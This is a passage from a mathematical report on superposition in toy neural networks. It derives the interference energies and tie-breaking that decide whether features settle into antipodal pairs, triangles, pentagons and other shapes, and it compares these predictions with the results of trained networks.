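The first part is the error the two neighbours would cause separately. The second is a three-vector energy, since it is non-zero only if the silent feature overlaps with both active ones. With $u = v = 0.3$, the separate errors add up to 0.06 and the three-vector term is 0.045. The three-vector term, $uv/2$, is $2uv\,\mathbb{E}[x]^2$, so it depends on the mean of the active values, whereas the separate errors depend on the mean square. An exponential distribution with mean $1/2$ therefore leaves the three-vector term unchanged and raises the separate errors by half.

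Overlaps of opposite sign make the signals cancel. If the silent feature has overlap $u$ with one active feature and $-w$ with the other, it receives $\mathrm{ReLU}(ux - wy)$. For $w \le u$ the average squared error is

$$\frac{u^4 - (u-w)^4}{12uw} = \frac{u^2}{3} - \frac{uw}{2} + \frac{w^2}{3} - \frac{w^3}{12u},$$

and for $w \ge u$ it is $u^3/(12w)$. When both overlaps have the same size $r$, the error is $r^2/12$, a quarter of the $r^2/3$ that the positive overlap would cause alone. A feature that points away from a silent output thus protects it while active, and the coefficient of $p^2$ is negative.

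| Output | Overlaps | Contribution to the coefficient of $p^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both active features | $-s$ between them | $(2s^2-s^3)/3$ |
| Both active features | $+a$ between them | 0 |
| Silent feature | $+u$ and $+v$ | $uv/2$ |
| Silent feature | $+u$ and $-w$, with $w \le u$ | $-uw/2 + w^2/3 - w^3/(12u)$ |
| Silent feature | $+u$ and $-w$, with $w \ge u$ | $u^3/(12w) - u^2/3$ |
| Silent feature | both negative | 0 |

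Elhage and colleagues pointed out that small groups in orthogonal subspaces make compounding interference less likely. This is because a three-vector term in the table requires two active features from the silent feature's own group, and features in other groups contribute nothing to it.

### Breaking the ties

For $m+1$ features in $m$ dimensions, the zero-energy arrangements range from a regular simplex to one antipodal pair with every other feature on its own axis. None of them has a positive overlap, so the outputs of inactive features stay at zero and only the first row of the table applies. Adjusting the lengths or biases lowers the loss only at order $p^3$, as it did for the antipodal pair alone.

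The antipodal pair costs $1/3$. In the simplex, all $m(m+1)/2$ pairs have overlap $-1/m$, and the total is

$$\frac{m(m+1)}{2}\cdot\frac13\Big(\frac{2}{m^2}-\frac{1}{m^3}\Big) = \frac13 + \frac{m-1}{6m^2}.$$

The simplex and the antipodal pair are the same arrangement at $m = 1$. For every larger $m$, the antipodal pair is better. The gap is widest at $m = 2$, where the values are 0.375 for the triangle and 0.333 for the antipodal pair. By $m = 10$ it has narrowed, with 0.348 for the simplex and 0.333 for the antipodal pair.

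Two effects nearly balance here. The simplex's squared overlaps add up to $(m+1)/(2m)$, close to half the antipodal pair's total of 1 when $m$ is large. But small overlaps produce up to twice as much loss per unit of squared overlap, because the loss is about $2s^2/3$ for small $s$ and only $s^2/3$ at $s = 1$. The difference arises because the ReLU keeps outputs from falling below zero, so interference can never reduce an active feature's output by more than the feature's own value, and a large overlap often reaches that limit.

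Without the limit, the cost would be $2s^2/3$ throughout and the simplex would be favoured. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes a similar contrast between whole models, in which a quadratic objective studied by Scherlis and colleagues favours one large block of overlapping features in cases where the ReLU model forms several smaller shapes. Their network computes squares of its inputs, so the cause may differ.

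The formula also ranks tied arrangements of larger sets of features. If the vectors form regular simplices in orthogonal subspaces, it gives $1/3 + (d-1)/(6d^2)$ for each simplex of dimension $d$, which is smallest for antipodal pairs ($d = 1$). For the earlier example of 45 features in 30 dimensions, the lowest total is 5, from fifteen antipodal pairs plus fifteen features on their own axes. Fourteen pairs plus a regular simplex of 17 vectors give 5.01, and fifteen triangles give 5.63.

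These differences are small in absolute terms. At $p = 0.05$, the loss is about 0.00095 for the triangle and 0.00083 for the antipodal arrangement, while dropping a feature would add about 0.0167. The slope along the flat region is also of order $p^2$, so gradient descent moves through the region more slowly than towards it, by a factor of order $1/p$.

For three features in a plane, one can check every tied arrangement by varying its three gaps. The lowest cost is $1/3$, at gaps of 180, 90 and 90 degrees. Gaps of 135, 135 and 90 degrees cost 0.431, more than the equilateral triangle, so the cost does not fall steadily from the triangle to the pair. The triangle is a shallow local minimum. Widening one gap to 125 degrees, with the other two equal, raises the cost by less than 0.0001, and beyond about 128 degrees the cost falls until it reaches $1/3$. A network that reaches the triangle can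 therefore stay there even though a better arrangement exists. Terms of order $p^3$ can be larger than this barrier, so the $p^2$ terms alone do not determine whether the triangle remains a local minimum at ordinary values of $p$.

### Is a triangle best for three equal features?

Elhage and colleagues wrote that, for three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions, it "doesn't seem surprising" that the best strategy is an equilateral triangle. They compared the directions that $W$ discards. The triangle discards $(1,1,1)$, which has all three features active and is the rarest pattern in sparse data, while an antipodal pair discards $(0,1,1)$, which needs only two active features. They extended the argument to simplices in any dimension and called the simplex "in some sense the minimal possible superposition".

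At unit length and zero bias, the calculation above contradicts this for the model's own loss. An example shows where the argument fails. Suppose the first two features have values 0.9 and 0.4 and the third is zero. With the triangle, the ReLU receives 0.7, $-0.05$ and $-0.65$, so the output is $(0.7, 0, 0)$ and the squared error is 0.20. If the first two features form the antipodal pair, the output is $(0.5, 0, 0)$ and the error is 0.32. If either is paired with the third feature instead, the output is exact. The average error over the three possible pairings is 0.107.

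The triangle loses no information on this input if at most two features are ever active, since an ideal decoder could then recover 0.9 and 0.4 exactly, as in the earlier colour example. The toy model's decoder can only take inner products with the same three vectors and apply a ReLU, and it fails when two features are active at once. The discarded direction measures the loss that no decoder can avoid, whereas the loss at order $p^2$ comes from information that this decoder fails to use.

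The triangle does better under other criteria. Ivanitskiy and colleagues consider inputs whose active values are all 1 and require only that the non-zero outputs be those of the active features. They show that a suitable bias achieves this for every input with up to $k$ active features exactly when, for each feature, the $k$ largest positive overlaps plus the sizes of the $k-1$ most negative ones add up to less than $l_i$. A regular simplex meets this condition up to $k = m$, but an antipodal pair fails at $k = 2$ because the two signals cancel.

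The distribution of active values also affects the squared error. The next table gives the coefficient of $p^2$ for the two arrangements of three features in a plane, at unit length and zero bias.

| Active values | Equilateral triangle | Antipodal pair and one feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Uniform on $[0,1]$ | 0.375 | 0.333 |
| Exponential with mean $1/2$ | 0.333 | 0.25 |

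The first row uses $2s^2$ for the loss from a pair. For exponential values with mean $1/2$, the smaller of $x$ and $sy$ is also exponentially distributed, and the loss is $s^2/(1+s)^2$. When values vary widely, a weak active feature often occurs with a strong one and is reconstructed as zero whatever the exact overlap, so large overlaps add relatively little loss. The pair energy at zero bias ranks arrangements the same way for every distribution of values, but the tie-break depends on the distribution.

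Elhage and colleagues also left the triangle out of their theoretical phase diagram for three features in two dimensions, in which one feature's importance varies. For uniform values, the omission makes little difference at small $p$. Pairing the two least important features gives a loss of $(I_2+I_3)/6$, whereas the regular triangle gives $(I_1+I_2+I_3)/8$. The two smallest importances make up at most two thirds of the total, so the pair's loss is lower for any choice of importances.

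### Negative biases amplify joint activity

A bias threshold hides single interference signals, but two signals that are each too weak to pass it can pass it together. The best pentagon in the one-active limit shows how strong this effect is. From the length of 1.170 and bias of $-0.282$ that Chen and colleagues list, neighbouring vectors have an overlap of $a = 0.423$. One active neighbour costs a silent feature

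$$\frac{(a-\tau)^3}{3a} = 0.0022 .$$

With both neighbours active, the signal is $a(x+y) - \tau$. Writing $c = \tau/a$, the average squared error is

$$a^2\Big(\frac76 - 2c + c^2 - \frac{c^4}{12}\Big) = 0.047 ,$$

about 21 times as much. In a pentagon with unit lengths and zero biases, one active neighbour costs 0.032 and two cost 0.111, only three and a half times as much.

The other pairs matter as well. A silent feature in the pentagon has positive overlaps with its two neighbours and negative overlaps with the two distant vectors. At zero bias, the distant vectors cancel so much of the neighbours' interference that the overall coefficient of $p^2$ for silent outputs is negative. With the best bias, the threshold has already removed most of that interference, so there is less left to cancel and the coefficient is positive. The following values cover all five features together.

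| Source of loss in the pentagon | Unit length, zero bias | Best length and bias at order $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of $p$ | 0.318 | 0.079 |
| $p^2$, active neighbours 72° apart | 0 | 0.242 |
| $p^2$, active features 144° apart | 1.299 | 1.723 |
| $p^2$, silent outputs | −0.337 | 0.169 |
| Coefficient of $p^2$, total | 0.962 | 2.135 |

Optimising for inputs with a single active feature reduces the first coefficient to a quarter and more than doubles the second. The largest entry comes from the distant pairs, whose negative overlaps add no loss at order $p$. When both features in such a pair are active, each suppresses the other, and the threshold lowers both outputs further. How small $p$ must be before the first term dominates depends on the ratio of the two coefficients.

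The contrast is sharper still if the threshold exceeds every single overlap. Interference at order $p$ is then exactly zero, and adding up the interference from single features predicts none for any input. Suppose that $u$ and $v$ are both below $\tau$ but their sum is above it. The silent output is positive only when both active values are near 1, and the average squared error is

$$\frac{(u+v-\tau)^4}{12uv}.$$

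If both overlaps equal the threshold, this is $a^2/12$. The order-$p$ loss therefore does not reflect these errors. It also does not favour a higher threshold to prevent them, since raising the threshold beyond the largest overlap worsens the reconstruction of the active feature and removes no further interference from single neighbours.

In the half-cube arrangement of 16 vectors in five dimensions, each vector has ten neighbours with overlap 0.2 at unit length and five vectors at $-0.6$. With the threshold at the largest overlap and the best squared length of 1.375, the order-$p$ loss is $0.0107p$ per feature. Each feature also has 45 pairs of neighbours that can together exceed its threshold when both are active. These pairs add $0.284p^2$ to its loss, not counting any extra error on the active features.

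### Three active features

Likewise, the third-order coefficient for a set of three features is the error when all three are active minus the contributions of its smaller subsets. It is zero for a silent output with zero bias and only positive overlaps, because the square of $ux + vy + wz$ contains only squares and products of two values, whose averages are already counted at orders $p$ and $p^2$.

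New terms appear where the ReLU cuts in. In the equilateral triangle with all features active, each output falls short by the smaller of $x_i$ and the mean of the other two values. The average total error is $1/2$, against $3/8$ from the three pairs, and the exact loss at unit length and zero bias is

$$L = \tfrac38 p^2 + \tfrac18 p^3 .$$

The antipodal arrangement still has a loss of exactly $p^2/3$, because its third feature does not interact with the pair. The triangle therefore has a higher loss at every $p$, at least with these lengths and biases. Lengthening the triangle's vectors to a squared length of about $1 + 0.34p$ removes most of the $p^3$ term but leaves the $p^2$ term unchanged.

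A threshold postpones interference to higher orders. Let a silent feature have positive overlaps $u_1, \dots, u_k$ with $k$ active features, and suppose that any $k-1$ of them together stay below the threshold while all $k$ exceed it by $\varepsilon$. The average squared error is then

$$\frac{2\,\varepsilon^{k+2}}{(k+2)!\;u_1u_2\cdots u_k}.$$

For $k = 1$ this is the cubic term in the one-active loss, and for $k = 2$ it is the formula above. For $k = 3$ it becomes $\varepsilon^5/(60u_1u_2u_3)$, with a weight of $p^3$. If all overlaps equal 0.1 and the threshold is 0.25, interference causes errors in silent outputs only when three or more features are active. The condition of Ivanitskiy and colleagues contains the same sum, since they set the bias to minus the sum of the $k$ largest positive overlaps.

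The active feature's own loss grows roughly as $\tau^2p/4$, even at the best length. Doubling the threshold $\tau$ so that the ReLU still zeroes the sum of two equal overlaps therefore roughly quadruples that loss.

When many features are active at once, there are too many individual terms to follow, so *Emergent phases of superposition* replaces the sum of all incoming signals with Gaussian noise. The noise variance is the product of the number of active features, the mean square of their values, and the mean squared overlap. The products $u_iu_j$ drop out because positive and negative overlaps nearly balance. In the paper's trained networks with 10,000 features, the average overlap between unit vectors is typically about $-1/(n-1)$. The approximation loses the fine structure of the arrangement, and the paper notes that it overestimates how much noise passes the ReLU.

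## How rare the features must be

The pairwise picture comes from the part of the loss that is proportional to $p$. It can predict how a network arranges its features only while the terms with higher powers of $p$ do not change which arrangement has the lowest loss. The obvious quantity to check is $np$, the average number of active features in an input. With five features and $p = 0.05$, $np$ is 0.25, and only about 2 per cent of inputs have more than one active feature. With 400 features and $p = 0.01$, $np$ is 4, over 90 per cent of inputs have more than one active feature, and only 7 per cent have exactly one.

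The pairwise picture does not require $np$ to be small, so it can still be useful in the larger case. Suppose a network stores the 400 features in 200 hidden dimensions as antipodal pairs, each on its own axis. Every pair has a loss of exactly $p^2/3$, so the network's loss is $200p^2/3$, or about 0.0067 at $p = 0.01$. Dropping just two of the 400 features would add the same amount. Most inputs have several active features, but these nearly always belong to different pairs, and features in different pairs do not interfere with each other.

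### Features that overlap

Let $z$ be the number of other features whose vectors overlap with $W_j$. Output $j$ depends only on the values of its own feature and these $z$ neighbours. In the earlier inclusion-exclusion expansion, applied to the error in this output alone, any set containing a feature outside this group contributes nothing, because switching that feature on or off leaves the output unchanged. The expansion is therefore a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $z+1$, however many features the network has.

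The polynomial has $z+1$ terms with one active feature and $z(z+1)/2$ terms with two. If the terms are of similar size, the $p^2$ part is about $zp/2$ times the $p$ part. Dropped features with a zero vector do not count towards $z$, because they have no effect on the other outputs.

For antipodal pairs $z = 1$, and for pentagons in separate planes $z = 4$. At $p = 0.01$, the chance that an active feature has at least one active neighbour is 1 per cent for antipodal pairs and 3.9 per cent for pentagons. The chance that at least one of the other 399 features is active is 98 per cent.

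Elhage and colleagues noted in passing that each feature in their trained networks often interfered with only a few others, which makes the loss on inputs with one active feature more important relative to the rest. Such inputs need not be common in the data, because the coefficient of $p$ measures the loss when a feature is active and its neighbours are inactive, regardless of which features in other groups are active.

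### Many small overlaps

The number of neighbours is uninformative when every feature overlaps slightly with all the others, as happens in networks with many hidden dimensions and far more features. Then $z = n-1$, but each overlap is small, so the size of the total signal reaching a silent output matters more than the number of its sources. If the vectors have length 1 and form a tight frame, the squared overlaps of one vector with all the others sum to $n/m - 1$, so for $n$ much larger than $m$ the signal has a variance of about $np/(3m)$. The number of active features per hidden dimension, $np/m$, must therefore be small.

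If $np$ is also large, the repulsion between pairs no longer describes the loss, and the Gaussian approximation applies instead. The best arrangements then minimize the sum of squared overlaps, which is the frame potential of the linear network, and all tight frames are equally good.

*Emergent phases of superposition* derives the loss in this regime. The best threshold $\tau$ is $\sqrt{2\log(1/p)}$ standard deviations of the noise. At the best length it costs each active feature $\tau^2/4$, as it did in the one-active limit. For values uniform on $[0,1]$ the total loss is then about

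$$\frac{(np)^2}{6m}\,\log\frac1p ,$$

compared with $np/3$ for a network that stores nothing. The network stores every feature only if $m$ is larger than roughly $np\log(1/p)$, and a narrower one drops some of them. In trained networks with 10,000 features, the widths at which this change occurred fell onto one curve when divided by this scale.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues reach nearly the same limit under a less demanding criterion that only requires the right outputs to be non-zero. They prove that, for unit vectors that form a tight frame with all overlaps well below $1/\log n$ in size, a bias near $-1/2$ picks out exactly the active features with high probability as long as $np$ is much smaller than $m/\log n$. They can guarantee this for every input with up to $k$ active features only when $k$ is at most about $\sqrt m$. Typical inputs are easier than the worst ones because overlaps of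 both signs largely cancel.

### The pentagon with one rarer feature

In small networks, one can check how large $p$ can be before the expansion in $p$ becomes inaccurate by adding up its terms. A good test case is the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues trained at $p = 0.05$. It changed to two antipodal pairs when one feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, with activation probability $qp$ for $q \approx 0.4$.

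Gradient descent has trouble moving from one arrangement to another, and Elhage and colleagues found networks with two hidden dimensions much harder to optimise than those with three. They therefore trained each network several times and kept the solution with the lowest loss. The higher-loss solutions were also useful because they gave the loss of each arrangement on both sides of the change. The factor of 2.5 is the point where the two losses cross, which is also what the expansion should predict.

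The following estimate is this report's own calculation from the earlier formulas. The two antipodal pairs have a loss of $2p^2/3$, and the dropped feature adds $qp/3$. A positive bias on the dropped feature would lower this only negligibly. For the pentagon, the estimate uses the length of 1.170 and the bias of $-0.282$ that Chen and colleagues found to be best in the one-active limit. It holds both fixed for all five features and keeps the pentagon regular.

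With equal features, the coefficient of $p^2$ for this pentagon is 2.135, summed over its ten pairs. Each feature belongs to four pairs, two at 72 degrees and two at 144. By symmetry the pairs that include the rare feature account for two fifths of the total, or 0.854, and their probability is $qp^2$. The other six pairs account for 1.281. In units of $p/3$ the losses are:

| Source of loss | Two antipodal pairs, rare feature dropped | Rigid pentagon |
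|---|---|---|
| One active feature | $q$ | $0.190 + 0.047q$ |
| Two active features | $2p$ | $3p\,(1.281 + 0.854q)$ |
| Total at $p = 0.05$ | $q + 0.100$ | $0.382 + 0.176q$ |

The first row alone gives the crossing already found at $q = 0.20$, or 5 times rarer. Including the second row moves it to $q = 0.34$, or 2.9 times rarer. Inputs with two active features account for most of the difference between the one-active prediction of 5 and the measured factor of 2.5. They favour the antipodal arrangement because only two pairs of its features disturb each other, compared with ten in the pentagon.

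The estimate holds the pentagon fixed, but training can adjust it. If its common length and bias readjust to $p = 0.05$, the squared length falls from 1.37 to about 1.28 and the bias shrinks to about $-0.245$. This lowers the pentagon's loss by less than 2 per cent and moves the crossing from 2.9 to 3.0. Letting the angles change, or giving the rare feature its own length and bias, would lower the loss further, so these adjustments move the prediction further from 2.5. The estimate also leaves out inputs with three or more active features, which could move the prediction either way.

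The formula also predicts that the crossing occurs when the fifth feature is 4.5 times rarer at $p = 0.01$, 4 times rarer at $p = 0.02$, and 1.9 times rarer at $p = 0.1$. Repeating the experiment at $p = 0.01$ would test the expansion where the omitted terms are much smaller.

The pentagon also shows that $zp$ can be a misleading guide to the size of the corrections. With five equal features at $p = 0.05$, $zp$ is only 0.2, but the $p^2$ term of the pentagon's loss is 0.0053, larger than the $p$ term of 0.0040. The length and bias that are best for one-active inputs shrink the $p$ term and enlarge the $p^2$ term. They make the two terms equal at $p = 0.037$, compared with $p = 0.33$ at unit length and zero bias.

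The choice of arrangement is more robust than the value of the loss, because the alternative to the pentagon is antipodal pairs that drop the fifth feature, which adds 0.0167 to the loss at $p = 0.05$. For five equal features, the pentagon has about half the loss of the antipodal pairs at this $p$. To second order, and with the best positive bias for the dropped feature, the pairs become better only above $p \approx 0.15$. In a similar experiment with five features of unequal importance, Elhage and colleagues found a pentagon at $p = 0.1$ and antipodal pairs at $p = 0.2$, which fits this estimate. The comparison is only rough, however, because unequal importance reduces the loss from dropping the fifth feature.

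### The first-order loss with power activations

For their networks with an odd power $r$ in place of the ReLU, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner prove how the achievable loss depends on $p$, up to constant factors. These networks have outputs $x'_i = \big((W^TWx)_i\big)^r$ and no biases. All features are equally important, and active values are distributed symmetrically around zero. The result is in terms of $G$, the amount by which the loss falls below that of a network with $W = 0$.

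Let $\mu_k$ be the average of the $k$-th power of an active value, and let $a_{ii}$ stand for the squared length $l_i$. To first order in $p$,

$$G = p\Big(2\mu_{r+1}\sum_i l_i^{\,r} - \mu_{2r}\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^{2r}\Big) + O(p^2).$$

Scaling all the vectors by a common factor removes the averages from the bracket, which then becomes a fixed multiple of

$$F = 2\sum_i l_i^{\,r} - \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^{2r} = n - \sum_i (1-l_i^{\,r})^2 - 2\sum_{i<j} a_{ij}^{2r}.$$

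The second form, a rearrangement of theirs, has the same structure as the ReLU loss at zero bias, except that it penalizes overlaps of either sign.

The bound on $F$ uses the matrix $B$ with entries $a_{ij}^{\,r}$. Then $F = \mathrm{tr}(2B - B^2) = \sum_k(2\lambda_k - \lambda_k^2)$, where the $\lambda_k$ are now the eigenvalues of $B$. Each nonzero eigenvalue contributes at most 1, so $F$ is at most the rank of $B$. The same algebra bounds $F$ by $m$ for the linear network, but raising the entries of a matrix to a power can increase its rank. The $r$-th power of an inner product $u\cdot v$ is the inner product of two longer vectors, one listing all products of $r$ coordinates of $u$ and the other listing the corresponding products for $v$. These vectors have $m^r$ entries, so the rank of $B$ is at most $m^r$.

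Many of these products differ only in the order of their factors, so the limit can be lowered to the number of distinct products, $\binom{m+r-1}{r}$. For cubic activations in two dimensions, the limit is 4, compared with 8 from $m^r$ and 2 for a linear network. Four vectors at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, with the best common length, reach $F = 3.2$. At order $p$, the cubic network gains as much from these four overlapping vectors as it would from 3.2 features without interference.

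The finite-field arrangement of $m^r$ vectors shows that $F$ can reach a small constant times $m^r$. For $r = 3$ and $m$ a power of two, the overlaps are at most $4/\sqrt m$ in size, which guarantees only $F \ge m^3/4097$. But the first-order loss depends on the sum of $a_{ij}^6$, not on the largest overlap. For random unit vectors the average of $a_{ij}^6$ is about $15/m^3$, so $m^3$ random vectors give $F \approx m^3/16$. Gradient descent would therefore not need to find the finite-field structure to reach the same scaling.

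### Bounds beyond the first order

The theorem extends these results to all values of $p$. For large enough $m$ and $n > m^r$, the largest possible reduction satisfies

$$C_1\min\big(p\,m^r,\; m\,p^{1/r}\big) \;\le\; \max_W G \;\le\; C_2\,p\,m^r,$$

with constants that depend only on $r$ and on the distribution of active values. The earlier limit of a constant times $m$ for bell-shaped values also applies, and a network whose vectors do not overlap achieves only a constant times $pm$.

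The upper bound $p\,m^r$ also uses the fact that each output is a linear function of the $m^r$ products of $r$ hidden values. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner replace each output with the best linear function of these products, which can only increase the reduction in squared error. One can rewrite the products as at most $m^r$ uncorrelated combinations, each of which reduces the squared error by at most $\mu_2\,p$, the variance of a single feature. The argument involves no approximation in $p$.

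The lower bound changes form at $p = m^{-r}$. For smaller $p$, the lower bound matches the upper bound up to a constant, so the reduction is proportional to $p\,m^r$, as the first-order term predicts. At $p = m^{-r}$, a network that stores $m^r$ features has on average one of them active per input. Nearly all the stored vectors overlap with each other, so $p$ times the number of overlapping features also reaches 1 there. The total number of features $n$ can be much larger than $m^r$, so the first-order term can still give the right scaling when $np$ is well above 1.

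The construction stores fewer features when $p > m^{-r}$, and a rough version of the noise argument gives their number. With $s$ stored features, the interference at an output has variance of order $ps/m$. The activation raises the interference to the power $r$, so the squared error at each of the $s$ outputs is of order $(ps/m)^r$. The total gain from reconstructing the stored features is of order $ps$. This gain outweighs the total error as long as $ps$ is at most of order $m\,p^{1/r}$, which is the second expression in the lower bound.

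The next table evaluates these expressions for $r = 3$ and $m = 10$, with all constants set to 1. The values show how the quantities scale and are not predictions of actual losses. The last column is the smaller of $p\,m^r$ and $m$.

| $p$ | Features stored in the construction | Reduction without overlaps | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 1000 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
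| 0.01 | 215 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 46 | 1 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The gap between the bounds is widest at $p = m^{1-r}$, which is 0.01 in the table. There the upper bound is of order $m$ and the lower bound is of order $m^{1/r}$. For cubic activations with $m = 1000$, these scales are 1000 and 10.

Simulations did not settle which bound is closer to the truth. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner numerically optimised cubic networks with 6,000 features and 10 or 15 hidden dimensions. At small $p$ the reduction grew in proportion to $p$, as the theorem requires. At larger $p$ they compared the results with a curve proportional to $p^{1/3}$, drawn through the observed value at $p = m^{-3}$, and called the outcome ambiguous. With $m$ this small, the bounds differ by a factor of at most about 5 or 6, which the unknown constants could hide.

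They call the true growth rate above $p = m^{-r}$ perhaps their most interesting open problem, and expect that if either bound is loose, it is the upper limit proportional to $m$. Their proof of that limit does not use the form of the activation, so other activations could still do better than odd powers. For a ReLU with a bias, the Gaussian approximation in *Emergent phases of superposition* gives a capacity of about $m/\log(1/p)$ active features per input, which is only a logarithmic factor below $m$.

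## What trained networks do

Two sets of experiments show how closely trained networks match these predictions. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 features over a range of activation probabilities, where inputs with several active features affect the loss. Chen and colleagues trained small networks only on inputs with exactly one active feature, for which the one-active loss is exact.

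### Feature dimensionality

In the larger experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave 400 features equal importance, used 30 hidden dimensions, and varied only $p$. They plotted 30 divided by the sum of the squared lengths $l_i$. This ratio is roughly the number of dimensions per stored feature. As $p$ fell, the curve levelled off at 1 and again at 1/2, where the features formed antipodal pairs.

An average over all features hides the differences between them, so they also defined a dimensionality for each feature:

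$$D_i = \frac{l_i}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes $j = i$. A feature orthogonal to all others has $D_i = 1$. In an antipodal pair of unit vectors the sum is $1 + 1$, so each feature has $D_i = 1/2$. In an equilateral triangle it is $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14$, which gives $2/3$. A dropped feature counts as 0.

The trained features clustered at a few fractions, which Elhage and colleagues list as 3/4 (tetrahedron), 2/3 (triangle), 1/2 (antipodal pair), 2/5 (pentagon), 3/8 (square antiprism) and 0. The eight corners of a square antiprism lie on two parallel squares, one turned 45 degrees relative to the other.

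Each fraction is the number of dimensions a shape spans divided by its number of corners. Elhage and colleagues also observed that the dimensionalities add up to about $m$ when the features are "packed efficiently". Both facts follow from a short argument. Write $M = WW^T$, and assume that the feature vectors span all $m$ dimensions. The definition becomes $D_i = l_i^2/(W_i^T M W_i)$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

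$$D_i \le W_i^T M^{-1} W_i, \qquad \sum_i D_i \le \mathrm{tr}(M^{-1}M) = m .$$

The sum reaches $m$ only if every feature vector is an eigenvector of $M$. Eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are orthogonal, so the features must divide into groups in orthogonal subspaces, and each group must be a tight frame. A group of $s$ vectors of equal length in $d$ dimensions has $D_i = d/s$, whatever that length is.

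The average curve lacks this last property. In the one-active limit, pentagon vectors are longer than 1, so the curve would be at 0.29 for pentagons instead of 2/5. Vectors in antipodal pairs have lengths close to 1, which may be one reason the plateau at 1/2 is so visible.

No cluster of individual features matches the plateau at 1. When $p$ is large, the network behaves like the linear model, for which any projection onto 30 dimensions is equally good if all features are alike. The features' squared lengths then add up to 30, but each feature's dimensionality equals its squared length, which can be anything between 0 and 1.

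Dimensionality squares the overlaps, so it does not record their signs. Two features with identical vectors interfere as strongly as possible, yet they have $D_i = 1/2$, the same value as an antipodal pair. Identifying an antipodal pair therefore also requires checking the signs of the overlaps.

### Which shapes the energy explains

The table compares ways of arranging 400 equal features in 30 dimensions. The last column gives the order-$p$ loss with the best biases and lengths, or an upper bound on that loss, in units of $p/3$.

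| Arrangement | Dimensionality | Features stored | Order-$p$ loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 orthogonal features | 1 | 30 | 370 |
| 10 tetrahedra | 3/4 | 40 | 360 |
| 15 triangles | 2/3 | 45 | 355 |
| 30 antipodal pairs | 1/2 | 60 | 340 |
| 15 pentagons | 2/5 | 75 | 328.6 |
| 10 square antiprisms | 3/8 | 80 | at most 324.5 |
| 15 hexagons | 1/3 | 90 | 323.0 |
| 10 icosahedra | 1/4 | 120 | at most 300.7 |
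| Three large groups | 1/18 and 1/8 | 400 | at most 25.0 |

The pair energy most clearly explains the cluster at 1/2, since antipodal pairs are the only way to store 60 features in 30 dimensions without positive overlaps. It also explains the antiprism, which has a lower loss than the cube. At zero bias and the best length, the best antiprism has a loss of 1.63, while a cube's eight corners have a loss of exactly 2, the same as an octahedron with two features dropped. With a threshold at the largest overlap, the losses are 0.44 for the antiprism and 0.74 for the cube.

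Some of the division into orthogonal subspaces also follows at order $p$. For five features in three dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found dimensionalities of 2/3 and 1/2, rather than the 3/5 that an equal division would give each feature. These are the values one expects from a triangular bipyramid, which consists of a triangle and an antipodal pair at right angles to it. Kuperberg's theorem requires this split into orthogonal subspaces at zero energy. It does not cover the pentagonal bipyramid, which has seven corners in three dimensions and which they also found, with features at 2/5 and 1/2.

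The order-$p$ loss does not explain why the groups stay small, since larger groups can have a much lower loss. The last row of the table shows this by combining known constructions. In 16 dimensions there are nine orthonormal bases in which vectors from different bases have overlaps of $\pm1/4$. Together with their opposites, they make 288 vectors. In seven dimensions there are 28 equiangular lines, which give 56 vectors, and those on different lines have overlaps of $\pm1/3$. One copy of the larger set and two of the smaller fill 30 dimensions and store all 400 features, with less than a thirteenth of the loss of antipodal pairs.

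The $p^2$ terms rule this arrangement out unless the data are extremely sparse. Each vector in the 16-dimensional group has 128 neighbours with positive overlap, so 8,128 pairs of neighbours can together pass a threshold that neither neighbour passes alone. By the earlier formula for such pairs, their errors cancel the group's whole advantage over antipodal pairs at $p \approx 0.004$. Higher thresholds would raise that limit somewhat. Pentagons have far fewer such pairs of neighbours and, by the earlier second-order estimate, beat antipodal pairs once $p$ falls below about 0.15.

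Neither order accounts for the triangles and tetrahedra. Take four features competing for two dimensions, with unit lengths and zero biases for the stored features and the best constant output for the dropped ones. The exact losses are

$$\tfrac23p^2 \ \text{(two pairs)}, \qquad \tfrac p3 + \tfrac{p^2}{8} + \tfrac{p^3}{8}\ \text{(triangle)}, \qquad \tfrac{2p}{3} - \tfrac{p^2}{2}\ \text{(two orthogonal features)} .$$

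The pairs have the lowest loss below $p = 4/7$ and the orthogonal features have the lowest loss above it, so the triangle is never the best of the three. Adjusting lengths and biases might change this, or training might have stopped at triangles that are local minima. In the earlier $p^2$ calculation, the equilateral triangle was a local minimum, but with a very small barrier around it.

Elhage and colleagues followed a network during training whose features all ended in antipodal pairs. They saw individual features jump from one dimensionality to another, with the loss dropping suddenly at each jump. They thought the geometry was in some ways "too elegant to be true" and expected it to be at least partly specific to the toy model.

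### Training on one-active inputs

The sweep's results combine the effects of the $p^2$ terms with the effects of training. Chen and colleagues removed the $p^2$ terms by training on inputs with exactly one active feature. They used six features and two hidden dimensions, for which the hexagon's loss is 0.0482 and the pentagon's is 0.0687.

The experiments used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes each step on a small random batch of the data. In one experiment, each network started at a square disturbed by Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01, a start chosen so that the runs would pass through critical points with high loss. The runs used 1,000 training inputs and lasted 4,500 epochs (passes through the data), with batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005. In a second experiment, 400 runs started from networks sampled from a Bayesian posterior, described below, and lasted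 5,000 epochs.

The loss in these runs plateaued for long stretches at the loss values of critical points that Chen and colleagues had already classified. They list 18 families for this case. Many are squares with dead corners, where a feature has a vector at a corner of the square but a bias so negative that its output is always zero. Others differ in how many of the dropped features have a positive bias.

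The observed transitions fall into four sequences. The losses below come from the closed formula, in which each unstored feature adds $1/18$ to the loss and each positive bias on a dropped feature subtracts $1/144$.

| Features stored at successive plateaus | Positive biases on dropped features | Loss at each plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.264, 0.215, 0.167 |
| 1, 2 | 1, 0 | 0.271, 0.222 |
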